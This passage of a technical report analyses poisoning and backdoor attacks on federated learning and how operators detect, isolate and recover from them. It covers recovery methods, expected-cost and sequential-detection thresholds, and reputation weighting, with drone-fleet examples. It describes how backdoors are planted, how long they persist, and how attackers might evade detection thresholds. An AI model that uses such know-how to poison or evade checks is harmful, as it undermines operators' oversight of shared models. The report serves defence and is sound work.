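| Water to dry | 6% without the attack, 31% with it | 85% without, 73% with |
| Gravel to asphalt | 3% without, 44% with | 80% without, 70% with |
| Severely uneven to smooth | 10% without, 50% with | 75% without, 69% with |

In the last case, overall accuracy fell by less than six points, but the model now judged half of the severely uneven roads to be smooth. An operator who watches only overall accuracy will underestimate such an attack. *FedTrident* therefore weights each error by (*e*/2)^*d*, where *e* is Euler's number (about 2.718) and *d* is the number of steps between the true and predicted conditions on a scale of danger. Mistaking a wet road for a dry one is one step and counts 1.36 times, while mistaking ice for a dry road is five steps and counts 4.6 times. The drone company could use a similar scale, with a missed crack in an insulator counting more than a sound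 insulator reported as cracked.

Thirty poisoned cars in a hundred is a strong attack. A single device with bad data does far less damage, as Kuchida's experiment showed. But if nobody removes it, it pushes the model in the same direction in every round it joins.

How quickly the damage occurs depends on the attack. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), one manipulated update from a single attacker raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% in one round. Bad training data alone failed to plant the backdoor that quickly. Waiting for a review therefore adds little harm if the attack is fast, because it has succeeded before anyone reads the flag, but more if the attack is slow, because each further round adds to the damage.

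A recovery method called Crab, described in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough measure of how quickly poison builds up when attackers take part throughout. The server looks for the latest saved model that the attackers had not yet significantly affected. That model came from round 5 to 7 of 40 when a low proportion of the 20 devices were attackers, and from round 2 or 3 when half were. Jiang and colleagues expect the model to be poisoned already by the time the operator identifies the culprit, because detectors need several updates from a device to judge it confidently.

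### Why poison outlasts the attacker

A backdoor can remain in the model after the device that planted it is excluded. Honest devices' data rarely contain the trigger, so training on that data does not directly correct the backdoor. It fades only as their updates happen to change the parameters it depends on.

Some backdoors last longer than others. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that a model lost a backdoor triggered by green cars sooner than one triggered by striped walls in the background. It suggests that green cars are closer to what honest devices photograph, so those devices' updates overwrite the backdoor. Even a fairly weak backdoor in a text model stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single poisoned update.

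Romandini and colleagues also tested exclusion alone, removing the attackers and letting the honest devices train for ten more rounds. The backdoor weakened, but not to the level of a model trained without the attackers. Uneven data across the honest devices makes poisoning harder to detect, but it also made the backdoor fade somewhat faster, because more varied updates disturb more parameters.

### Restoring a saved model

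The simplest repair is to go back to an earlier version. Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, built this into every round of a method they call FPP. In their main test, with 12 devices, a round went as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to nine devices, which test it on their own data and report the loss.
2. The server averages the nine losses.
3. If the average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discards the current model and restores the approved one. It also lowers the reputation scores of the devices that trained in the discarded round.
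4. Otherwise the server approves the current model and saves it.
5. The six devices with the highest losses train the next version.

One of the 12 devices was an attacker that sent either random noise or a reversed version of its update. Plain averaging collapsed under both attacks. FPP still converged to about 80% accuracy, roughly what it reached without an attacker. The server never inspects individual updates, so FPP works with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the sum of all updates. Hospitals that refuse to reveal their individual updates can therefore still use it.

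A backdoored model would pass this check, however, because a backdoor leaves the loss on ordinary data nearly unchanged. Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work. The rule also compares each model with the last approved one, so an attack that raises the loss by 20% per round passes every time and doubles the loss in four rounds. Devices can also lie about their losses. If eight honest devices report a loss of 1, a ninth that reports more than 3.25 pushes the average over the limit and makes the server discard a good round.

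Going back further is harder because the operator has to know where to stop. In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) note that the operator does not know in which round the attack began, and so may have no version to trust. An earlier version is more likely to be clean, but returning to it discards more work from honest devices.

### Replaying training without the device

The most reliable repair is to retrain the model from scratch with only the remaining devices. Researchers compare every other repair method with this one. Retraining takes as long as the original training, and Romandini and colleagues point out that nobody can safely use the compromised model in the meantime.

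FedRecover shortens the devices' part of this work by reusing what they sent the first time:

1. During ordinary training, the server stores every version of the model and every device's update.
2. After detection, the server removes the poisoned devices and returns to the initial model. The remaining devices train normally for the first 20 rounds.
3. From then on, the server estimates each update instead of asking for it. The estimate is *g* + *H*(*w′* − *w*), where *g* is the stored update, *w* the stored model of that round, *w′* the recovered model so far, and *H* an approximation of how the update changes when the model changes.
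4. The devices compute real updates in every tenth round, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

The correction in step 3 is essential. When Cao and colleagues replayed the stored updates without it, the recovered model was little better than random guessing, because each stored update had been computed from a poisoned model. With the correction, FedRecover matched full retraining. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 devices had planted a backdoor that worked every time. After recovery, the backdoor worked 1% of the time and the model misread 7% of ordinary digits, the same as after full retraining. Over 2,000 rounds, the schedule in steps 2 and 4 requires about 223 real rounds, which is why the devices saved 88% of their work on average.

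Cao and colleagues also tested FedRecover with imperfect detection. With up to half of the honest devices wrongly removed, it did as well as full retraining without those devices. Both models lacked the removed devices, so this shows that replay tolerates false positives but doesn't show whether losing the devices mattered. Missed attackers were a bigger problem because they kept poisoning the model in the rounds that used real updates. Under plain averaging, FedRecover did worse than full retraining when the detector missed at least 40% of the attackers.

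Replaying training in this way requires the server to store the devices' past updates. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million devices, each taking part in 100 rounds with a small image model, would need 100 terabytes of storage. At about one megabyte per update, the drone company would need roughly 100 gigabytes for 100 rounds of its whole fleet. The stored updates are also a privacy risk, since a thief could use them to reconstruct the devices' private data. *PDLRecover* (2025) proposes a way to protect the stored models while the remaining devices rebuild the shared one. Under secure aggregation, the server has no individual updates to store, so the hospitals that chose it can restore a saved model but cannot replay training.

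Crab needs less storage and less replay. The server stores updates only from the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most, and within those rounds only from the 70% of devices that contributed most, or 42% of all updates. It then replays from the latest model that the attack had only lightly affected, instead of from the beginning. In the hardest test on handwritten digits, with half of 20 devices planting a backdoor, accuracy had fallen to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for full retraining. The backdoor's success rate fell to around 10%, which is what chance would produce with ten classes.

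### Removing the influence directly

Federated unlearning removes a device's contribution from a trained model without repeating the training. FedRecover and Crab are federated unlearning methods in a broad sense, but other methods work directly on the finished model.

The most direct way to remove a barred car's influence is to subtract its past updates from the model. *FedTrident* keeps a running sum of the updates that the server accepted from each car. When it bars a car, it divides that car's sum by the average number of accepted cars per round and subtracts the result from the model. This requires storing only one total per car. The correction is approximate because the honest cars computed their later updates from a model that already contained the poison, and subtraction doesn't remove that indirect effect.

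FedUP removes connections instead. The server compares the latest models from honest and poisoned devices, finds large parameters that differ most between the two groups, and sets them to zero in selected layers. In the tests this affected 3–12% of the parameters. The honest devices then train further to repair the damage. Against backdoors, the share of poisoned images on which the attack worked fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two points. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for full retraining. The method needs only the last round's models, but in the tests the attackers were active in that round. An attacker who poisons once and then behaves honestly would probably leave too little difference for FedUP to find.

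*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that keeps the poisoned devices' last ten updates. FAUN averages these updates and adjusts the result towards the most harmful direction, which it finds with a small set of clean data. It then subtracts that direction from the model over ten rounds while the honest devices continue training, and finishes with 40 ordinary rounds. The paper tests FAUN on handwritten digits, with six of 20 devices poisoned, and compares it with other methods, including FedEraser, which replays stored updates after correcting their direction with fresh training.

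| Method | Accuracy after an attack on overall performance | Backdoor success after recovery | Accuracy after a backdoor attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338–376 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744–790 s |
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

Before recovery, accuracy was 70.4% under the first attack, and the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time. All five methods removed nearly all of the backdoor, so they differ mainly in accuracy and time. FedRecover took almost twice as long as the full retraining it is meant to replace. The 88% saving is in the devices' work, while the server spends time computing the estimates. FedRecover may still suit a company with a large server and drones with small batteries.

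FedRecover's lower accuracy is harder to reconcile with the original results. Zhao and colleagues trained for 200 rounds instead of 2,000 and ran the other methods with their default settings, which may not have suited the shorter training. FAUN's advantage also depends on having clean data at the server, which a hospital consortium may not be able to collect.

### What recovery costs and what it cannot undo

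These times leave out the resources the operator uses before any attack. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) counts computation and data traffic over both training and unlearning, because some methods change ordinary training to make later removal easier. Measuring only the removal would understate the resources those methods use. With such a method, the drone company would use the extra resources every month, even when no drone is poisoned.

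Recovery also gives attackers a new target. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes BadUnlearn, an attack by devices that escaped detection and take part in the recovery. An attacker may also try to trigger recovery repeatedly until training stalls, so FedUP limits how often recovery can run. An operator that starts a recovery at every flag would be especially exposed, which is one reason to confirm a suspicion first.

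A tested recovery method makes waiting for that confirmation much safer. Suppose the company's detector needs three rounds to raise a credible flag and a review takes three more. The model will have absorbed three rounds of poison if the company excludes the drone at once, or six if it waits for the review. The company has to repair the model either way, so waiting only makes the repair somewhat larger. If it had kept no earlier versions of the model and no updates, it would have to retrain fully or hope that the poison fades, and every extra round would make relying on that hope riskier.

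No method, however, reverses what the poisoned model has already done. If a drone has reported a cracked insulator as sound, repairing the model doesn't correct that report. The company would have to repeat the inspections made with the affected versions and make sure every drone replaces its copy of the model, including drones that were offline during the repair. How long it is safe to wait therefore depends less on how the model is trained than on what people do with its answers in the meantime.

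## When is isolation worth its cost?

An operator can decide whether to isolate a suspected device during a review by comparing the expected harm from isolating it with the expected harm from flagging it. Each is the probability that the choice is a mistake multiplied by the harm that mistake would do.

### The expected-cost rule

The derivation below is this report's own, although it leads to a standard result in statistics. It uses four quantities:

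- *p* is the probability that the device is poisoned, given the evidence so far.
- *L* is the harm per round if a poisoned device stays.
- *D* is the disruption per round if the operator isolates an honest device.
- *T* is the number of rounds until the review ends.

Isolation is a mistake only if the device is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*DT*. Flagging is a mistake only if the device is poisoned, so its expected cost is *pLT*. Isolation has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*DT* < *pLT*. *T* cancels, so the condition is *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

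This assumes that *L* and *D* are in the same unit and stay constant from round to round. It also assumes that isolation stops all further harm, and that the review takes equally long either way and reaches the right answer. Isolating a poisoned device loses nothing in this model, because its contribution was worthless. *L* includes only harm that isolation would prevent, so damage already done to the shared model does not affect the choice.

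Cost-sensitive classification, which treats some errors as worse than others, uses the same threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits it to Elkan and writes it as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. Here, *D* is the cost of the false positive and *L* is the cost of the false negative.

Suppose the drone company counts the loss of one honest drone's data for one round as one unit of harm, so that *D* = 1 for exclusion from training. If a poisoned drone does 9 units of harm to the shared model per round, then under the rule the company should exclude a drone when *p* exceeds 1/10.

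Grounding is a separate decision, because exclusion already protects the shared model. Suppose grounding an honest drone does 20 units of harm per round, since someone else has to inspect its power lines, and a poisoned drone left flying does 9 units of harm through its own false reports. Grounding is then worthwhile only if the probability that the drone is poisoned exceeds 20/29, or about 0.69. All these harm figures are invented, but the probabilities in the table come from the earlier calculations, except for the round figure of 0.50.

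| Evidence | *p* | Expected cost per round of keeping the drone in training | Of excluding it | Of letting it fly | Of grounding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 18.2 |
| Three flags in a row, with errors that recur on the same drones | 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 17.6 |
| Flags from both an update detector and a runtime monitor | 0.39 | 3.51 | 0.61 | 3.51 | 12.2 |
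| An even chance | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 10.0 |
| Three flags in a row, with independent errors | 0.90 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 2.0 |

A single flag does not justify grounding the drone, and it falls just short of justifying exclusion from training. If the drone is as likely as not to be poisoning the training, the company should exclude it but keep it flying, and ground it only if the evidence is strong.

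Many of the drones that a detector flags by mistake have rare data, so losing them often does more harm than losing an average drone. If losing a drone from the salty coast does 5 units of harm per round instead of 1, the threshold for excluding it rises to 5/14, or 36%. The harm also grows with each similar drone that the company has already excluded. If the company keeps the same *D* for one flag after another, it could remove nearly every coastal drone, even if each decision looked right on its own.

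The assumption that isolating a poisoned device loses no useful work is weakest for grounding, because a drone with manipulated training data may still take good photographs for a human inspector. If the company loses *D* = 20 units of useful work whether or not the drone is poisoned, grounding is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *D*/*L*. With *L* = 9, grounding is never worthwhile, because *D*/*L* is greater than 1 and *p* is a probability.

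### Restart costs and growing harm

When isolation has a fixed cost, the length of the review no longer cancels out, and a longer review favours isolation because it spreads that cost over more rounds. Suppose returning an honest device to service costs *F*, for example because an engineer has to check and re-enrol it. Isolating an honest device then costs *DT* + *F*, so the operator should replace *D* in the rule with *D* + *F*/*T*. If *F* is 6 units, the drone company's threshold for exclusion is 44% for a one-round review, 25% for three rounds and 14% for twelve. At *p* = 0.2, it should leave the drone in training during a three-round review but exclude it during a twelve-round one.

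Accelerating harm also lowers the threshold for exclusion. If a poisoned drone does 9 units of harm in the first round, 18 in the second and 27 in the third, the average over a three-round review is 18. Without a restart cost, the threshold falls from 10% to 1/19, or about 5%, and a single flag is enough to justify exclusion. Over a twelve-round review, the threshold falls below 2%.

The risk of irreversible harm can justify even a very disruptive halt. Suppose a hijacked drone has a 1% chance per round of causing an accident with a loss of 5,000 units. This adds 50 units to *L* and lowers the threshold for grounding the drone from 69% to 20/79, or about 25%. A tested way of repairing the shared model reduces *L*, which raises the threshold.

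### When to withhold a final decision

The rule covers only what happens during a review, and the operator must also decide whether a review is worth having. In machine learning, a system with a "reject option" can decline to classify a case, often so that a person can look at it. The best-known rule for this dates from 1970 and carries the name of its author, Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and withholding an answer costs *c*, which is less than one half, the rule works as follows:

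1. Estimate *p*, the probability that the case is positive.
2. If *p* is above 1 − *c*, answer "positive".
3. If *p* is below *c*, answer "negative".
4. Otherwise, withhold the answer.

With *c* = 0.2, the system withholds any answer that has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

The drone company's two errors have different costs, so its limits for acting without a review are not symmetrical. Suppose 100 rounds remain in the season and a review costs 30 units. Shutting out an honest drone for the season costs 100 units, and clearing a poisoned one costs 900. If *p* is the probability that the drone is poisoned, removing it without a review has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when *p* is above 70%, because (1 − *p*) × 100 is then less than 30. The company should clear it without a review only when *p* × 900 is less than 30, which means *p* is below about 3%. Between these limits,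 a reliable review is worth its cost, which rises when reviewers are busy.

A classifier that withholds an answer can leave the question undecided, but a suspected drone keeps sending updates in the meantime. The company therefore needs both rules. It should review the drone at either 9% or 50%, but keep it in training during the review at 9% and exclude it at 50%.

Chow's rule deals with ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from novel cases, which are unlike the data the system learned from. If the company's detector has never seen salt damage, it may give the coastal drone a probability near 0 or 1 that is meaningless. Unfamiliar data are therefore a reason for review, whatever the value of *p*.

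### Deciding as evidence arrives

A detector produces new evidence in every round, so an operator can also wait before it even asks for a review. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a method for deciding when to stop waiting:

1. For each new observation, divide its probability if the device is poisoned by its probability if the device is honest.
2. Multiply this ratio by the ratios from all earlier observations.
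3. Stop and conclude "poisoned" if the product passes an upper limit, or "honest" if it falls below a lower one.
4. Otherwise, take another observation.

The sequential test's limits determine its error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains.

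*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of each error. A test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. Wald's test needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. But if the coin lands heads only 55% of the time, the average rises to 235 and the test detects the bias in only 48% of cases. An attacker who poisons more gently than the operator expected would likewise take longer to detect and escape detection more often.

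The drone company's detector flags 95% of poisoned drones and 10% of honest ones, so each flag multiplies the odds of poisoning by 9.5. Each round without a flag divides them by 18 (0.90/0.05). With 10 poisoned drones among 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 99. Reaching the 10% threshold for exclusion takes an 11-fold increase in the odds, and reaching the 69% threshold for grounding takes a 220-fold increase. One flag isn't enough for either. Two in a row multiply the odds by about 90 and three by about 857, so the company should exclude a drone after the second consecutive flag and ground it after the third.

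These limits depend on how rare poisoning is. Wald's usual upper limit when both error rates are 5% is about 19, which would mean only a 16% probability of poisoning in this fleet. The calculation also assumes independent errors. If the same honest drones keep getting flagged, three flags in a row may raise the probability only to 12%, as in the table.

### Catching a device that turns bad

Wald's test decides whether a device has always been honest or always been poisoned. But an attacker may hijack a drone mid-season, after months of normal operation. Quickest change detection is designed to find such a change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes its aim as detecting the change as soon as possible within a limit on false alarms.

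*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) describes a common method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The operator adds the logarithm of the ratio from Wald's test to a running sum and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold *h*. The sum can never fall below zero, so a device can't use past good behaviour to offset the evidence of a later attack.

For the company's detector, a flag adds 2.25 to the sum and a round without a flag subtracts 2.89. With *h* = 4, two flags in a row raise an alarm. A poisoned drone triggers one after 2.2 rounds on average, and an honest drone triggers one about every 110 rounds, so 990 honest drones would produce about nine false alarms per round. With *h* = 6.5, an alarm usually takes three flags in a row. The average delay in detecting a poisoned drone rises to 3.3 rounds, and false alarms fall to about one per round across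 the fleet. These figures again assume independent errors.

One extra round of delay thus removes about nine-tenths of the false alarms. In general, the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with *h*. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports Lorden's proof that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become very rare. Whether the extra delay is worth it depends on *L*. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) makes this point about computer-controlled physical systems, where the expected damage from an undetected attack depends directly on how the detector performs.

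*Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (Xie, Xian and colleagues, 2023) applies CUSUM to federated learning with a method called FedRR. The server assumes the first 50 rounds are free of attacks and uses them to find the few main directions in which honest updates vary. In each later round, it measures how much of each update lies outside those directions, ranks the devices by this amount, converts the ranks into scores and adds each score to the device's running sum. If all devices hold the same kind of data, every ranking of honest devices is equally likely, so the operator can calculate the false alarm rate in advance.

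In the experiment, five devices learned to read handwritten digits, and one turned malicious after round 50. Xie and colleagues set the threshold to allow one false alarm per 30 rounds on average. FedRR detected the attacker after 4.1 to 5.1 rounds, even when it had mislabelled only one training example in 250. A version that used only the size of the updates took about 8 rounds to detect bad data and 21 to 22 to detect manipulated updates. Xie and colleagues leave uneven data to future work. Such data would probably break the guarantee, because a device with unusual data would rank high in every round and its sum would grow until it raised an alarm.

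### Intrusion response as a stopping problem

Security researchers have also studied when to act on an uncertain alarm in ordinary computer networks. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, treat it as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender repeatedly chooses between acting now and waiting for more evidence. It works as follows:

1. Every 30 seconds, the defender counts security alerts and login attempts.
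2. From these counts, the defender updates the probability that an intrusion is under way.
3. If the probability has reached a threshold, the defender takes the next action on a fixed list. Otherwise, the defender waits.

The actions, in order, are revoking user certificates, blocking suspicious internet addresses, and blocking all outside traffic, which also cuts off legitimate users. Hammar and Stadler prove that thresholds of this kind are optimal and that each action needs a probability at least as high as the one before. The proof for several actions requires, roughly, that higher counts make an intrusion more likely. The drone example follows the same pattern, with exclusion needing less evidence than grounding.

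In one model of intrusion response, each step of normal service earns 1 point, each step of an intrusion loses 10, and stopping the intrusion earns a bonus. A defender whose only action is to end the service should wait at least until the probability of an intrusion passes 10%, because waiting one more step earns 1 point but risks losing 10.

Hammar and Stadler trained the thresholds in simulation and tested them on an emulated network of 31 components. The trained defender stopped nearly all intrusions and rarely acted before one had begun. It did much better than a defender who acted on every alert, and separate thresholds for each action worked better than a single threshold. The trained defender acted too early more often against the two attackers that caused fewer alerts.

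Unlike the expected-cost rule, the stopping model accounts for the chance to reconsider. A company that flags a drone today can still ground it next round if another flag arrives, so waiting is less risky than *pLT* suggests. This makes little difference for exclusion as long as restarting is cheap, because the server can keep examining an excluded drone's updates without using them and readmit the drone once *p* falls below the threshold. Grounding is harder to reverse, which is a reason to set its threshold somewhat above 69%.

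Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their attacker follows a fixed script and that the defender learns when to act but not which action to choose. A real attacker who knew the company's threshold could limit the poisoning to stay just below it. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) addresses the choice of action. Its defender uses current beliefs about the attack to decide which component to restore first and how. Each step's time is counted once for every component still waiting, so a slow repair is penalized most when much of the system is down.

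### What operators of training clusters do

Companies that train large AI models face a similar choice many times a day. They spread one training job over hundreds or thousands of machines that work in lockstep, so one bad machine can slow or stop them all. The suspected machines are faulty rather than malicious, but the published figures show how operators act when waiting can hold up the whole job and isolating a machine disrupts little.

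*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system designed to prioritize rapid isolation over finding the exact fault. When a job hangs without an error message, the system compares what the training processes on each machine are doing. It treats the largest groups of processes doing the same thing as healthy, finds the group of machines that the outliers share, removes that whole group and restarts the job. In a job on 9,600 graphics processors (GPUs), such a group has eight machines, of which typically only one or two (12.5% to 25%) are faulty.

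The expected-cost rule supports this practice. A job of that size runs on 1,200 machines. If removing a healthy machine wastes one machine's time, while leaving a faulty one keeps all 1,200 waiting, the threshold is 1/1,201, or less than 0.1%. The restart doesn't affect the comparison because a hung job must restart anyway. In one incident, ByteRobust removed six machines and resumed training with spares. Engineers then tested the six for several days and found defective processors in two. Keeping the job idle during those tests would have wasted far more machine time than temporarily losing four healthy machines.

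ByteRobust removes a machine immediately for a clear fault such as a missing GPU, but waits for repeated alerts, for example two within five minutes, before removing one over network problems, because these often clear up without intervention. In a three-month job, training made productive progress for up to 97% of the total time.

A system at Amazon varies its response with the harm. Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, describe three levels:

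| Effect on training | Response |
|---|---|
| No visible slowdown | Keep the machine running, mark it "pending verification" and watch it more closely |
| A sustained slowdown of about 10% | Wait until the job next saves its progress, then act |
| A slowdown of 20% or more, or a stall | Restart at once with a replacement machine |

A larger slowdown means a larger *L* in the rule, so Amazon isolates sooner. The detector wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy machines and missed 7.8% of bad ones. Liu and colleagues limit the harm from these errors by making the early repair steps light and reversible. A removed machine can return after passing a one- to two-hour test, but one that enters the repair process three times within a week goes straight to replacement.

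Other operators isolate first and diagnose later. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a cluster where each machine multiplies two arrays of numbers before a job starts. If the calculation fails, the scheduler bars the machine and moves the job elsewhere. In the cluster described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a machine that fails a check run in the background gets no new jobs until it has been repaired and tested for 2 to 2.5 hours.

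Isolating a machine is much more disruptive when no spares are left. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 63 machines running jobs that needed 60 of them. The first three exclusions caused little disruption, but a fourth would stop the job. After one hardware replacement, a licensing problem kept machines out of the pool, and automatic restarts failed for hours because fewer than 60 were available. Loading the saved model and data at each restart also took 33 minutes on average.

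Lablup's operators often kept suspect machines busy with small, separate jobs. One machine ran such jobs the whole time it was excluded from the large ones. In the same way, a drone barred from training can keep inspecting power lines.

The example of training clusters supports quick isolation only under similar conditions. A spare machine can do exactly the same work as the one it replaces, but no spare drone has last month's pictures of salt damage. When a training job hangs, the operator knows something is wrong and only has to find out where, whereas a federated system may flag a device when none is poisoned. A faulty processor also doesn't change its behaviour to avoid detection or get healthy machines removed, as an attacker might.

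### When nobody knows the numbers

The main objection to all these rules is that an operator rarely knows *p*, *L* or *D*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice, and that error costs are usually unknown too. The problem is especially severe for poisoning, because there are few confirmed cases for estimating *p*, and *L* depends on what the attacker intends.

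A detector's score cannot be used directly as *p*. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cost threshold needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% should be positive. Uncalibrated scores can only rank cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds that fixed thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident.

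*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) shows the effect in a medical screening example. Missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for acting is one third. For one group of patients the true probability is 40%, so the doctor should act. An overconfident model lowers the estimate to 23%, below the threshold, and the whole benefit of using the correct threshold is lost.

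Despite this objection, an operator can decide without exact numbers. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that applying Chow's rule only requires knowing whether *p* is above or below a threshold. That threshold, *D*/(*D* + *L*), equals 1/(1 + *L*/*D*), so it depends only on the ratio of the costs. An operator who can estimate that a poisoned device does between three and thirty times as much harm as the loss of an honest one therefore has a usable range of thresholds.

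Suppose the drone company can give only such ranges. It puts *L*/*D* between 3 and 30 for exclusion, so the threshold lies between 3% and 25%. It puts *L*/*D* between 0.1 and 1 for grounding, so the threshold lies between 50% and 91%.

| Estimate of *p* | Exclude from training? | Ground? |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | Unclear | No |
| 30–45% | Yes | No |
| 55–80% | Yes | Unclear |
| Above 91% | Yes | Yes |

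The ranges are enough to decide most of these cases. In the rest, the company can compare the worst outcomes. With *p* between 5% and 15% and *D* = 1, excluding the drone is at most 0.8 units per round worse than flagging it, while flagging it can be up to 3.65 units per round worse than excluding it. A cautious company would therefore exclude the drone, provided its data are not rare and it is easy to readmit.

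## What lies between flagging and isolation?

Flagging a device leaves its influence on the shared model unchanged, while excluding it removes that influence. Between these responses, an operator can reduce the device's weight, track its behaviour with a reputation score, suspend it temporarily or ask it for more evidence. The operator can also handle a whole suspicious round more carefully instead of acting against individual devices.

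### Reducing a device's weight

The expected-cost rule appears never to favor a response between flagging and isolation. Suppose a device counts at a fraction *w* of its normal weight, and both the harm from a poisoned device and the benefit from an honest one are proportional to *w*. If *p* is again the probability of poisoning, *L* the harm per round and *D* the disruption per round, the expected cost is *pLw* + (1 − *p*)*D*(1 − *w*). This is linear in *w*, so it is always lowest at full weight or at zero.

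Partial weight makes sense if harm grows faster than weight, which is plausible for bad training data because averaging can dilute it. If harm grows with the square of the weight, the expected loss becomes *pLw*² + (1 − *p*)*D*(1 − *w*). This is lowest at *w* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (2*pL*), or at full weight if that exceeds 1. The table uses the drone company's earlier figures, *D* = 1 and *L* = 9.

| Probability of poisoning | Best weight | Expected cost at that weight | At full weight | With exclusion |
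|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 56% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 12% | 41% | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 39% | 9% | 0.58 | 3.51 | 0.61 |

Reducing the weight helps most when the evidence is weak. At 39% it is hardly better than exclusion, which is simpler. Reducing the weight also fails against an attacker who scales up an update, since an update multiplied by 1,000 is still 500 times its normal size at half weight. The operator therefore has to limit the size of updates as well.

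*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measures. The server shrinks any update larger than the median to the median size. It also keeps a reputation score between 0 and 1 for each device and compares it with a threshold that starts from 0.5.

| Class | Reputation score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | At or above the threshold | Full |
| Suspicious | At least half the threshold, but below it | The score divided by the threshold |
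| Untrusted | Below half the threshold | None |

In a test with 100 devices, 30 of which sent random noise, the shared model classified 85.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with graded weights and 76.7% without them. The difference stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 points as the share of attackers varied from 5% to 30%, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping honest devices that a yes-or-no rule would have excluded.

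FLARE did much worse against colluding devices that imitated the statistics of honest updates. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell to 0.29. Younesi and colleagues say this score measures how well FLARE finds attackers, but they also report a score of 0.86 when there were no attackers. The scores may therefore describe how well the shared model classifies images, but in either case the defence failed against this attack.

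If only part of an update is suspicious, reducing the weight of the whole update also weakens the parts that aren't, so FedSurrogate replaces the suspect layers and keeps the rest.

### Scores that build up over many rounds

FLARE's score combines three kinds of evidence: whether an update points the same way as the device's earlier ones, how far it lies from the other updates in the round, and how regularly the device takes part and responds. Every device starts at 0.5, gains 0.05 after a round of normal behaviour and loses 0.15 after a suspicious one. With the threshold at 0.5, two suspicious rounds take a new device to 0.20, which is low enough for exclusion. It then needs six normal rounds to return to 0.5.

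These two numbers determine how often a device can look suspicious without losing trust in the long run. If a device looks suspicious in a share *q* of rounds, its score changes by 0.05(1 − *q*) − 0.15*q* per round on average, which is zero at *q* = 25%. In the earlier example with recurring errors, honest drones flagged in 2% of rounds would stay near the top of the scale, while those flagged in 90% of rounds would lose an average of 0.13 per round and soon face exclusion along with the poisoned ones. Making devices lose trust faster than they regain it is therefore safe for those with occasional false flags, but it doesn't protect honest devices that are flagged in most rounds, such as the drone on the salty coast.

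Before using FLARE, an operator has to resolve two details. Under the written rule, any device loses trust after suspicious behaviour, but in the published pseudocode only untrusted devices do. A device in the middle class would then gain trust even while the server was limiting its influence. The second detail is the threshold, which rises as the model settles and falls when many devices look suspicious, by 0.2 if 40% of them do. Lowering it prevents mass exclusion of honest devices, but also makes the system most lenient when an attack involves the most devices.

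*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives each device a penalty score instead of a trust score. In each round, the server sorts the updates into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. It adds a fixed penalty to each suspect device's score and subtracts a fixed reward from the others' scores, which can't fall below zero. The server can also permanently ban a device once its score passes a limit.

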